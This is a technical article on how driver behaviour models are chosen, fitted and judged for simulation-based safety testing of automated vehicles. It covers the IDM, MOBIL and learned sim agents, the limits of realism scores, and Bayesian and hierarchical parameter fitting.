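# Driver behaviour models in the safety validation of automated vehicles: calibration, predictive uncertainty and limits

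## What driver models do in automated vehicle safety testing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising. Driverless taxis use an ADS, as do cars that can take over on a motorway and let the person behind the wheel look away. Each ADS is designed to work within an operational design domain (ODD), which is a set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. Before a vehicle with an ADS carries passengers or goes on sale, the developer has to show that it is safe enough within that domain, usually by comparing it with human drivers.

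Much of the safety testing of automated vehicles takes place in simulation, where driver models stand in for human drivers. A driver model is a computable description of how a human driver perceives, decides and acts. It can be as simple as a response delay followed by a braking force, or as complex as a neural network trained on recorded traffic. In either case, errors in the model carry over into any safety conclusion based on it.

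### Why road miles cannot settle safety before release

The alternative, driving the vehicle on real roads and counting the crashes, is difficult because deaths are rare per mile. NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, projects that 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles travelled (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026).

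A short calculation gives the number of miles an ADS would have to cover without a death to show that it is no worse. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = 2.996, and λ ≈ 3/n.

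Statisticians call this the rule of three. Setting the bound equal to the human rate gives n = 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles. Human drivers at the 2025 rate would cause three deaths on average over that distance, with about a one in twenty chance of causing none.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths during the test, and a single death raises it to roughly 430 million miles. Showing a rate half that of human drivers would take about 545 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the ADS's own fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion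 miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet, if that rate is close to the human one.

The required test mileage rises as people drive more safely. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimated a fatality rate of 1.02 for the first half of the year, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. The full-year rate is a fairer basis because January to June tends to be the safer half. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

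Waymo, the US operator of driverless taxis, has now covered about this distance, reporting more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It accumulated these miles in service, so they could not have informed the decision to start the service, but they can settle questions about more frequent outcomes. Over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers on comparable streets in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and comes from the company itself, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not give a fatality rate.

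Counting miles also assumes that neither the software nor the roads change during the driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, credits the safety engineer Phil Koopman with observing that such assumptions are normally wrong. It also criticises Kalra and Paddock's framing, arguing that no developer starts from ignorance and that the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Some of that confidence comes from simulation.

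### From miles to scenarios

Most miles are uneventful and add little to an ADS's training or to the evidence that it is safe. Scenario-based testing concentrates on situations that could go wrong. A scenario describes a short stretch of traffic: the road, the vehicles on it, their starting positions and speeds, and the manoeuvres they make.

In a cut-in, a vehicle from the next lane moves in close ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under study, whether a human or an automated system drives it). For example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and another car enters its lane 25 metres ahead at a constant 20 metres per second. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 25/10 = 2.5 seconds. The ego driver responds after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 12 metres during the delay and by another 8.3 metres (10² / (2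 × 6)) while the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed, which leaves the cars 4.7 metres apart. Researchers who saw this event on video would classify it as a near-crash, meaning that only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a collision.

A single event gives an assessor little evidence, so the next step is to build a set of related test cases from it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Analysts collect road data from the operational design domain and work out which gaps and speeds are reasonably foreseeable there. They sample specific combinations from those ranges, simulate each one, and sort the results into collisions and non-collisions. How closely the cases follow real events varies, from reconstructed crashes used unchanged to large numbers of new cases sampled from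 statistical distributions, where only the distributions are based on road data.

There are several ways to run the cut-in on a computer, and they differ in who is able to react.

In a **recorded replay**, every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, follows its recorded path. Engineers feed the scene to the ADS and note when it detects the other car and when it commands braking, but its decisions don't affect the scene. Once the ADS would have acted differently from the human driver, engineers can no longer rely on the recording to tell them what would have happened next.

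**Counterfactual simulation** replaces the original driver's response with that of a driver model or an ADS. The cutting-in car keeps to its recorded path, while the model or ADS controls the ego vehicle. An ADS that starts the same braking after 0.5 seconds finishes 11.7 metres behind the other car, compared with 4.7 metres for the human driver. A driver model with a delay of 1.8 seconds hits the other car. The method works best over the few seconds after the cut-in begins. If the ADS had slowed down well before the cut-in, the other driver might have moved in earlier or in a different place, but the simulated car would still follow the recorded path.

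**Closed-loop simulation** gives the other car a driver model too, so that the road users react to one another. The other car may abandon its lane change if the ego vehicle closes the gap, or take the larger gap if the ego vehicle slows down. Scenarios sampled from distributions need a driver model to move the surrounding vehicles because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no recorded trajectories exist for them. This makes the simulation more flexible, but the realism of the whole scene now depends on that model.

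### Three jobs for a driver model

The first use of a driver model is as a **reference driver**, the standard of human performance that an ADS must match or beat. A United Nations forum adopted global ADS rules in June 2026 that require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. An assessor runs the reference driver and the ADS through the same scenarios and looks for cases where only the ADS crashes.

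In the cut-in above, a reference driver with a one-second delay avoids a collision whenever the gap is larger than 18.3 metres. If the modeller sets the delay at 1.8 seconds, that threshold rises to 26.3 metres. This standard is too low, because an ADS could hit the other car after a 25-metre cut-in and still match its reference, although the human driver in the recording coped. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the threshold falls to 12.3 metres, and the ADS fails for collisions that hardly any person would have avoided. Setting the standard too high can also make vehicles worse, as Wang and colleagues warn that an overcautious reference leads to an overcautious vehicle, which reduces mobility.

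As a **simulated road user**, a driver model controls one of the vehicles around the ADS. The typical fault in this role is a wrong risk estimate. Suppose an ADS collides only when another car cuts in less than 12 metres ahead, and that real drivers do this once in 10,000 cut-ins. If the simulated drivers do it once in 100,000, the simulated collision rate will be a tenth of the true rate. A check on average gaps would miss this error because the averages would hardly differ. Wang and colleagues stress that a well-fitted model can also produce realistic trajectories and still interact badly with the vehicles around it. If simulated drivers always brake to let the ego vehicle in, they will prevent collisions that the ADS's mistakes would otherwise cause, and the results won't show those mistakes.

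A single model with one set of parameter values generally cannot provide both the human baseline for judging an ADS and the human-driven vehicles around it. According to Wang and colleagues, a reference driver should recognise risk in time and handle the car with skill, whereas simulated traffic should include aggressive, timid and distracted people. Reproducing ordinary inattention more faithfully therefore makes a model better for simulating traffic but worse as a standard. A library of models can serve both purposes, and the EU-funded i4Driving project is developing one to do so, as CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours* describes.

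The remaining job is that of **predictor**, and it belongs inside the vehicle. An ADS has to estimate, many times a second, what the drivers around it are about to do. If its model gives a neighbouring car a 2% chance of moving over in circumstances where drivers do so 20% of the time, the ego vehicle holds its speed and brakes late. If the model errs the other way, the ego vehicle brakes for cars that stay in their lane, which is unpleasant for its passengers and may surprise the driver behind. (Wang and colleagues use "predictive model" in another sense, for any model that reproduces driving behaviour without representing the thinking behind it.)

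Unlike errors in the other two, a predictor's errors show up in the vehicle's own behaviour, where a good test can detect them. But if the developer uses the same driver model to control the simulated traffic, the other cars do what the ADS predicts, and the simulation cannot reveal that real drivers behave differently.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Engineers calibrate a driver model by choosing parameter values that make its output match recorded driving. Statisticians call probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A model can have either property without the other, so using one as evidence of the other can lead to a flawed safety argument. Calling the choice of parameter values "fitting" avoids the confusion.

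In a hypothetical example, an engineer fits a driver model to recorded lane changes, choosing the parameter values that best reproduce the gaps and speeds in the data. The engineer then applies the model to 1,000 occasions on which a car is travelling in the lane beside the ego vehicle. The model gives 100 of the cars a 90% chance of cutting in and the other 900 a 2% chance. Of the 100, 60 cut in, and so do 40 of the 900, or 4.4%. The model is properly fitted and useful, since it picks out 60 of the 100 cars that cut in, but its probabilities are wrong for both groups. An ADS that relied on them would overestimate the chance of a cut-in for the first group and, more dangerously, underestimate it for the second. The fitting did not prevent these errors because the engineer fitted gaps and speeds and never compared the probabilities with outcomes.

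A forecaster could ignore driver behaviour and give each of 1,000 cars a 10% chance of cutting in, based on roadside counts. If 100 of them cut in, the probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, even though no driver model was fitted. But they would be nearly useless to the automated vehicle because they do not show which cars are more likely to cut in. Calibrated probabilities are therefore useful only if the model also distinguishes between situations.

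### The order of the work

Analysts choose a driver model suited to the task and fit it to driving data. They then measure how uncertain its predictions are, which depends on how much drivers vary and how limited the data about them may be. They test the model on scenarios not used to fit it before using it to assess a vehicle. The developer submits the result for approval and, once the vehicle is in service, checks the predictions against what happens on the road.

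The order of the steps matters because later steps seldom correct errors made in earlier ones. If analysts fit a reference driver to everyday motorway traffic and don't test it on new scenarios, they won't know whether its response delay still holds at a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds. Simulating a million cut-ins would then reduce the statistical error in the comparison, but not any error in the delay.

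## Choosing a driver model for the task

Driver models fall into four broad families. Car-following rules set a driver's speed from the gap to the car in front, and lane-change rules determine when the driver moves over. Models of perception and decision also represent what happens before the driver acts, such as where the driver is looking and how long it takes to notice a hazard. Learned models use a neural network to reproduce recorded traffic without explicitly representing why drivers behave as they do.

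| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rules | Own speed, gap and closing speed to the car ahead | An acceleration or the next speed | Modest: a handful of parameters, from ordinary following |
| Lane-change rules | Accelerations of the driver and the neighbours, with and without the move | Change lanes or stay | Complete lane changes, which are scarce in motorway recordings |
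| Perception and decision models | The traffic scene and the driver's attention | Late, imperfect or mistaken responses | Experiments in simulators and on test tracks |
| Learned models | The map and everyone's recent movements | Several possible futures for each road user | Up to hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes |

### Car-following rules

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, is among the most widely used. It gives the driver's acceleration at each moment as

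acceleration = a[1 − (v/v0)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s0 + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v0 the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap, s*, has three parts: a minimum distance s0 for stationary traffic, the distance covered in the driver's preferred time gap T, and a margin that grows with the closing speed. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the equation's last term vanishes and the car accelerates towards v0. When s is shorter than s*, the driver brakes.

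Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s, with a desired speed of 33 m/s, is 60 metres behind a car and closing at 5 m/s. Take s0 = 2 metres, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². With a time gap T of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 2 + 45 + 61.2 = 108.2 metres. The speed term is 0.68 and the gap term is (108.2/60)² = 3.25, so the acceleration is 1 − 0.68 − 3.25, or about −2.9 m/s². With T = 1.0 second, the desired gap is 93.2 metres and the acceleration is about −2.1 m/s². Reducing T by half a second therefore weakens the braking by more than a quarter, which is why fitting T to recorded driving matters so much.

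The formula leaves out most of what makes people crash. An IDM driver never glances away, knows the gap and closing speed exactly, responds without delay and is never surprised. It also cannot steer around an obstacle. In the cut-in described earlier, where a car moves in 25 metres ahead at 10 m/s less than the ego vehicle, the IDM with a 1.5-second time gap produces braking of about 46 m/s², roughly five times what a car can achieve on a dry road. Simulators usually cap the value. With a cap of 8 m/s², the IDM driver would still be more than 18 metres behind the other car when their speeds matched, whereas the human driver ended up 4.7 metres behind. An assessor who used the IDM as a reference driver would therefore set a standard that hardly any person could meet.

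In simulated traffic, the same quick reactions make the test too easy for the ADS, because the drivers behind it always brake in time. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call rule-based drivers such as the IDM "overly accommodating and reactive". Replayed cars, by contrast, seem far more aggressive than their real drivers were, because they never give way.

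Two older models compute a speed at each time step instead of an acceleration. Gipps's 1981 model uses the lower of two speeds, one that brings the driver closer to the desired speed and one from which the driver could still stop if the car ahead braked hard. The Krauß model calculates a safe speed with a simpler formula, then caps it at the speed the car can reach in one step and at the driver's desired speed. It is quick to compute, and the traffic simulator SUMO uses it. Both models include a reaction time, but their drivers always leave enough room to allow for it.

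### Lane-change rules

Car-following rules cannot produce a cut-in, so modellers pair them with a lane-changing rule, usually MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"). Under MOBIL, a driver changes lanes only if the move is both safe and worthwhile. It counts as safe if the new follower (the car that would end up behind the driver in the target lane) would not have to brake harder than a set limit, typically 4 m/s². It counts as worthwhile if the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the gains and losses of the old and new followers multiplied by a politeness factor p, reaches a threshold, typically 0.1 m/s².

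For example, a driver stuck behind a lorry would gain 0.8 m/s² by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 1.0 m/s², and the old follower would be unaffected. With p = 0.5, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the driver changes lanes. With p = 1, it is −0.2 and the driver stays in lane. The accelerations come from a car-following model, so any error in that model affects the lane changes too.

MOBIL is hard to fit because even a large dataset can contain too few lane changes. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) used highD, which consists of more than 16.5 hours of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. It contains only about 14,000 lane changes, of which 5,600 take place entirely within the camera's view. They judged this too few for a reliable fit and instead drew each vehicle's MOBIL parameters from distributions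 around the standard values. A safety assessor who simulates cut-ins with MOBIL may therefore be relying on the part of the traffic model least supported by data.

### Models of perception and decision

Cognitive models, as Wang and colleagues call them, represent the steps between a hazard and the driver's response. A driver who is looking at a phone when the car ahead brakes does not respond until the next glance at the road, and may then misjudge the closing speed. Wang and colleagues recommend these models for simulating traffic that can surprise an ADS, because human error arises from the steps they represent.

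The same family can supply reference drivers, such as the ReD model, which represents the timing of human responses. But a reference driver needs different data. Wang and colleagues point out that people show their typical behaviour in routine driving and their best performance in critical situations. The developers of one Japanese reference driver therefore measured emergency braking by trained drivers and took the model's parameters from the results.

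The drawback of these models is that much of what they represent cannot be observed from outside the car. A drone recording shows when a car slowed down but not when its driver saw the hazard, so a late glance and a slow reaction can look the same. Researchers need experiments to tell them apart, and two European projects have run such experiments on a large scale.

The i4Driving project began in October 2022 and was to last three and a half years. Its researchers ran experiments on four driving simulators, in which participants drove through long, complex traffic sequences instead of isolated emergencies. CORDIS reports that the researchers varied the lighting and the drivers' age, gender and experience. The resulting model library runs in the open-source simulator OpenTrafficSim, where an automated vehicle can drive among the simulated humans. The i4Driving code models how drivers divide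 their attention, as well as social interaction and imperfect driving.

Aimsun, the simulation company that published *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, has also built the driver model into its traffic software and linked it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a test with 200 sampled situations, collisions occurred when the car ahead braked hard and speeds were high. Human drivers would be expected to show the same pattern, which a collision-free model could not produce. According to *i4Driving project*, an article from the European partnership for connected and automated mobility (CCAM Partnership), assessors can also use the models to compare an ADS with a whole population of drivers. For instance, an ADS might have to match the median driver or one near the top of the range.

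**BERTHA**'s driver model started from an analysis of about 4,700 drivers, in which researchers identified eight driving archetypes, according to the CCAM Partnership's *BERTHA*. The model has separate modules for perception, thinking, emotional state and control of the car. CORDIS describes it as mainly a Bayesian belief network, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables linked to it. In March, Connected Automated Driving announced in *Modelling holistic, personal, and cultural aspects of human driving* (2026) that several modules were available through an open-source data hub and CARLA. One reproduces where drivers look, and others cover how they assess risk and make decisions.

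Both projects have made models of human limitations available to any test team. The CCAM Partnership's articles describe methods and tools but give no figures for how closely either model reproduces real crash or near-crash rates. A team that adopts one still has to make that comparison for its own roads.

### Models learned from recorded traffic

The simplest way to train a learned model is behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the driver's next action in recorded situations. A network that predicts well can still drive badly in simulation, because its small errors carry the car into positions that are rare or absent in the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers therefore often continue training in closed loop, on scenes the network itself has generated, so that it learns to recover from its errors. Some add reinforcement learning,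 which rewards the network for the quality of whole scenes.

The best-known test of driver models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which dates from 2023. According to Montali and colleagues, entrants receive about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and simulate the next eight seconds. The challenge has 486,995 scenes for training and 44,920 for testing. Entrants submit 32 different futures for each test scene because the same situation could have developed in many ways.

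The realism score measures how probable the real future was, based on the simulated ones. To score speed, for example, the software sorts all of a car's simulated speeds into a histogram. If a quarter of them fall into the same bin as the car's real speed at some moment, that moment scores 0.25. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists ten such measures, which cover motion, interaction with other road users, and staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The final score is a weighted average of all ten.

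Even an exact replay of the recorded driving scores less than 1. A car that accelerates evenly through ten speed bins spends a tenth of its time in each, so its replay scores only about 0.1 for speed. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.833 for the recorded future and 0.399 for a crude model in which every road user keeps a constant velocity.

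Leading models now score close to the top of that range. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for a model that uses laser scans of the scene as well as recorded trajectories. This is 89% of the way from the constant-velocity score to the score of the recorded future. Five other models in the comparison score within 0.002 of it, some trained purely by imitation and others with reinforcement learning. Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

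### What the realism score misses

The score's strengths are that it covers road users' interactions as well as their individual movements, and that it doesn't require a model to reproduce one exact path. It measures safety less well. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse points out that collisions and departures from the road make up half of the score, but the scoring software records only whether each happened at least once in a simulated future. When Cornelisse added artificial collisions to recorded trajectories that scored 0.82, one collision in each of the 32 futures cut the score to 0.57, while a collision at every time step of a single future hardly changed it. The score also ignores timing, so braking early and braking late can receive the same score.

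Errors in the recordings distort the score further. In a sample of 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the scenes show ordinary driving. When Cornelisse removed every collision and road departure from the recorded trajectories, the score fell to 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

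Cornelisse treats this flawless driver as the ideal, which is debatable because some drivers in simulated traffic should make mistakes. But the realism score penalises the flawless driver mostly for failing to reproduce mistakes that no human made. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a model trained this way could learn to copy these errors.

A model can also score higher than another but drive worse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model scored 0.755, while models trained by driving among copies of themselves, with some guidance from human data, scored 0.725. But the imitation model collided more and completed fewer of its tasks. The challenge score also covers only designated road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds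 collision, off-road and traffic-violation rates for all moving road users in the scene.

Rare behaviour is a greater problem for safety work. Very close cut-ins, such as the one in 10,000 in the earlier example, will seldom appear among 32 futures per scene, so a model could get their frequency badly wrong with almost no effect on its score.

The challenge also has the entrant's model drive the automated vehicle, whereas in a safety test someone else's ADS drives it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested traffic models with a separate planner on nuPlan, another driving dataset. AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1% when it controlled every vehicle. When a rule-based planner drove the ego vehicle, the rate was 10.5%, counting only collisions between that vehicle and the simulated traffic. With a learned planner, it was 13.1%. The corresponding rates for Nexus, an earlier model, were 34.5%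 and 38.3%. Even the lowest of these rates is far above anything seen on real roads, so a tester who counted every simulated collision against the ADS would blame it for many that the traffic model caused.

Test engineers also want to adjust the traffic, for instance to see how an ADS handles impatient drivers. Lu and colleagues note that the highest-scoring models mostly lack such controls. Their own model has settings for safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration, in exchange for a lower realism score of 0.7145. These settings need checking, because in an early version the one meant to moderate speed brought 76% of the road users almost to a standstill.

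### Eight highway models compared

Jiang and colleagues tested rule-based and learned models in the same highway simulation. They fitted six models to the German motorway data. Three were car-following rules combined with MOBIL, and three were neural networks: a simple one that predicts a single action, a mixture density network that gives probabilities for several, and an attention-based network that also uses recent history. Two more models accelerated and swerved at random, as a baseline.

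| Model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps, with MOBIL | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß, with MOBIL | 0% | 0% |
| IDM, with MOBIL | 0.06% | 0% |
| Simple neural network | 63.13% | 75.36% |
| Mixture density network | 49.35% | 41.17% |
| Attention-based network | 44.60% | 4.99% |
| Random | 90.75% | 52.24% |
| Random, wider swerves | 98.17% | 87.16% |

Standard measures of realism did not reveal the problem. One of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. Averaged over speed, acceleration, following distance and relative speed, it was 0.03 for the simple neural network and 0.31 for the IDM. The first random model scored 0.05, so by this measure a vehicle that accelerated at random resembled human drivers more closely than the IDM did. The measure compares how often each value occurs, so a car can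 score well by having a normal mix of speeds and gaps while doing the wrong thing at each moment.

These crash rates are weak evidence about the leading models in the Waymo challenge, because Jiang and colleagues used small networks and trained them to copy one action at a time, without the closed-loop training that teaches a model to recover from its own errors. The near-zero rates of the rule-based models are not evidence of realism, because their rules are designed to prevent collisions and leave out the lapses that cause them.

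Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether realistic traffic is also the most useful for training an automated driver. They trained a driving policy in traffic from each of eight models, then tested every policy in traffic from all eight. In IDM traffic, the policy trained with the IDM earned an average reward of 26.9, less than each of the policies trained with the other five fitted models. Policies trained with the crash-prone neural networks also performed well among rule-based drivers, while policies trained in rule-based traffic tended to do poorly among the neural networks. They suggest that difficult traffic is better for training, provided that it keeps some structure, since the random models produced poor policies.

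No realism measure reliably identified the best traffic for training. Choosing by averaged divergence gave the best model, or one very close to it, for the highway task, but the worst for a second task in which a robot takes an object from a person's hand. A developer may therefore have good reason to train an ADS in unrealistic traffic, but success in training does not make that traffic suitable for a safety assessment. The assessment has to estimate what will happen among real drivers, and a driver model that crashes in half of its runs cannot provide that estimate.

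### Matching the model to the job

Car-following rules are easy to inspect and adjust, which helps when a regulator wants to know why a simulated driver braked. Learned models handle junctions and mixed traffic that no one has managed to write simple rules for. They can also predict several possible futures, which suits them to prediction inside the vehicle.

| Job | Suitable family | Main danger |
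|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | Perception and decision models, with response times measured in critical situations | A poorly chosen delay makes the standard too easy or impossible to meet |
| Simulated road user in ordinary motorway traffic | IDM, Gipps or Krauß, with MOBIL for lane changes | Drivers who always brake in time hide the ADS's mistakes |
| Simulated road user who is distracted or misjudges a situation | Perception and decision models | The crash rate depends on how often lapses occur, which is hard to measure |
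| Simulated road user at junctions and in dense city traffic | Learned models with closed-loop training | The traffic causes collisions that human drivers would avoid, especially around an unfamiliar ADS |
| Predictor inside the vehicle | Learned models that give probabilities for several manoeuvres | Confident but wrong predictions in situations that are rare in the training data |

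## Fitting a driver model to driving data

To fit a car-following model, an engineer replays the recorded movement of the car in front, simulates the car behind with the model, and adjusts the parameters until the simulated car moves much like the real one. For the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), this means finding values for the desired speed v0, time gap T, minimum distance s0, maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking rate b. Two engineers with the same recordings can end up with very different simulated drivers, because the result depends on which data they keep, which quantities they try to match and how they measure error.

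### From recordings to parameter values

A drone records vehicles' positions, and software derives speeds and accelerations from them, which amplifies small errors. Suppose each position is off by about 1 centimetre, independently from frame to frame, at 25 frames per second. Dividing the difference between two positions by 0.04 seconds gives a speed error of about 0.35 m/s. Repeating the step gives an acceleration error of about 15 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's maximum braking deceleration. Engineers therefore smooth the trajectories, but smoothing also flattens real events. For example, half a second of braking at 8 m/s², averaged over a full second, becomes 4 m/s². Ting, Lymburn and colleagues (2023), in *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective*, point out that differentiating and smoothing add errors, which the model should account for.

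Data selection can remove events that matter for safety. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models*, used recordings from the United States, Germany and Japan. They kept only cars with at least 30 seconds of data and dropped every trajectory in which the driver or any of the three vehicles ahead changed lanes. These rules left 109 trajectories and made the parameters easier to determine, but they excluded every cut-in.

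The engineer then chooses which quantity to match. Speed alone is a poor choice, since a simulated car that drives at the right speed but 10 metres too close has no speed error. The gap reveals this error, as well as small speed errors that persist, because a car that is 0.2 m/s too fast for 20 seconds ends up 4 metres too close. Acceleration shows how hard the driver brakes but is the noisiest of the three. *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues, 2024) matches the gap, as earlier studies did, while Punzo and colleagues add the gap and speed errors.

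How often the engineer resets the simulated car also matters. If the model receives the real gap and speed at every time step, it only has to predict the next fraction of a second, and its errors never build up. Adjenughwure and colleagues supply the real values only at the start, so the model has to produce the rest of the trajectory itself, as it would in a safety simulation.

Both studies measure the mismatch with the normalised root mean square error, which for the gap is

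NRMSE = √(mean of (recorded gap − simulated gap)²) / √(mean of (recorded gap)²).

Squaring the errors makes one error of 6 metres count as much as nine errors of 2 metres, so the fit favours parameters that avoid large errors. But within a trajectory, a 5-metre error counts the same whether the real gap at that moment was 50 metres or 8. An engineer who cares most about close following can divide each error by the real gap, but the model will then fit less closely at long distances.

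An optimisation algorithm searches for the parameter values that give the smallest error. It can stop at values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, so engineers run it more than once. When Punzo and colleagues repeatedly fitted their most complex model to the same trajectory, the search reached the same solution 95% of the time.

The last step is to inspect the residuals, which are the differences between recorded and simulated values. An average error of 2 metres may be harmless if it comes from steady following, but not if nearly all of it arises in the few seconds when the car ahead brakes. Plotting the residuals against closing speed distinguishes the two cases. Engineers should also look for parameters at the edge of their allowed range. Either a value outside the range would fit the data better, or the data hardly constrain the parameter.

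### From a best fit to a distribution

Minimising an error gives one value per parameter and no indication of how far off it might be. For that, the engineer needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data for given parameter values. Let y_t be the recorded gap at time step t, and f_t(θ) the gap that the model produces with parameters θ behind the recorded lead vehicle. The error e_t = y_t − f_t(θ) combines measurement error with everything the model leaves out. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood over n time steps is

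log L(θ, σ) = −n log σ − Σ e_t² / (2σ²) + constant.

The θ that maximises this expression also minimises the sum of squared errors, whatever the value of σ. An engineer who fits a model by least squares therefore implicitly assumes that the errors are independent and have equal variance.

Bayesian fitting multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before the engineer saw the data. The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of parameter values. In the earlier braking example, the IDM braked noticeably harder with a T of 1.5 seconds than with 1.0. If the posterior for T covers that whole range, the engineer can run the simulation with values from across the range and see whether the safety conclusion changes, which a single best value of 1.25 seconds would not show.

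The width of the posterior depends on the independence assumption, and driving data violate it, as Ting and colleagues note. A driver who is 3 metres further back than the model predicts will still be about 3 metres further back one frame later, so the second measurement adds almost no information. A common remedy is to let each error depend on the previous one:

e_t = φe_(t−1) + u_t,

where φ is the correlation between successive errors and the u_t are independent with standard deviation σ_u. Apart from a term for the first time step, the log-likelihood becomes

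log L(θ, φ, σ_u) = −n log σ_u − Σ (e_t − φe_(t−1))² / (2σ_u²) + constant.

Accounting for the correlation between successive errors can greatly increase the standard errors of fitted parameters. A 20-second recording at 25 frames per second has 500 time steps. If the correlation φ between successive errors is 0.98, errors fade over about two seconds. For estimating an average, the 500 steps then carry as much information as 500 × (1 − 0.98)/(1 + 0.98), or about five, independent measurements. A fit that treats all 500 steps as independent gives a standard error ten times too small. For the time-gap parameter T, which largely reflects the average gap, a reported standard error of 0.04 seconds might really be 0.4 seconds.

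### Separating drivers from noise

Simulated traffic needs a realistic range of drivers as well as a typical one. The obvious method is to fit each driver separately and use the spread of the fitted values, but that spread mixes real differences between drivers with the error in each fit. A hierarchical model estimates the two together. It applies the likelihood above to each driver i and adds a second level for the population:

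T_i ~ Normal(μ, ω²),

where μ is the average time gap and ω the true spread between drivers.

Suppose the separate fits have an average T of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and each fit has a standard error of 0.4 seconds. The variance of the fitted values is the variance between drivers, ω², plus the squared standard error, so ω = √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 seconds. The model also moves uncertain individual estimates towards the average. If a driver's own recording gives a T of 0.6 seconds, the model shrinks its distance from the average to 0.3²/0.5², or 36%, of the original, giving an estimate of about 1.2 seconds.

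The effect is greatest for the most aggressive drivers. With a spread of 0.5 seconds, 5.5% of simulated drivers have a T below 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.4% with a spread of 0.3 seconds. A simulation based on the separate fits would therefore contain about 14 times as many extreme tailgaters as it should. Ignoring the correlation in time would bring the error back, because the standard error would be 0.04 seconds instead of 0.4 and the hierarchical model would attribute almost the entire spread to real differences between drivers.

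*A probabilistic approach for the calibration of incomplete microscopic traffic models* (2023) applies a related method to the IDM. The method assigns vehicles to groups in advance, estimates a distribution of parameter values for each group, and includes a term for the model's error. In highway traffic simulated with SUMO, it gave better posterior distributions than an existing method. Tests on simulated traffic cannot establish whether real drivers fall into such groups.

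### What ordinary driving leaves undetermined

More data narrow the posterior only for parameters that affect the recorded behaviour. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, and some of the IDM's parameters are not identifiable in steady following. The closing speed Δv is close to zero, so the term vΔv/(2√(ab)) nearly vanishes and the comfortable braking rate b has almost no effect on the data. The gap then depends on s0 + vT, with an adjustment for the desired speed. At a constant 30 m/s, this sum is 47 metres whether s0 is 2 metres and T is 1.5 seconds or s0 is 5 metres and T is 1.4 seconds. Recordings at several speeds would separate s0 from T, but no amount of steady following would determine b.

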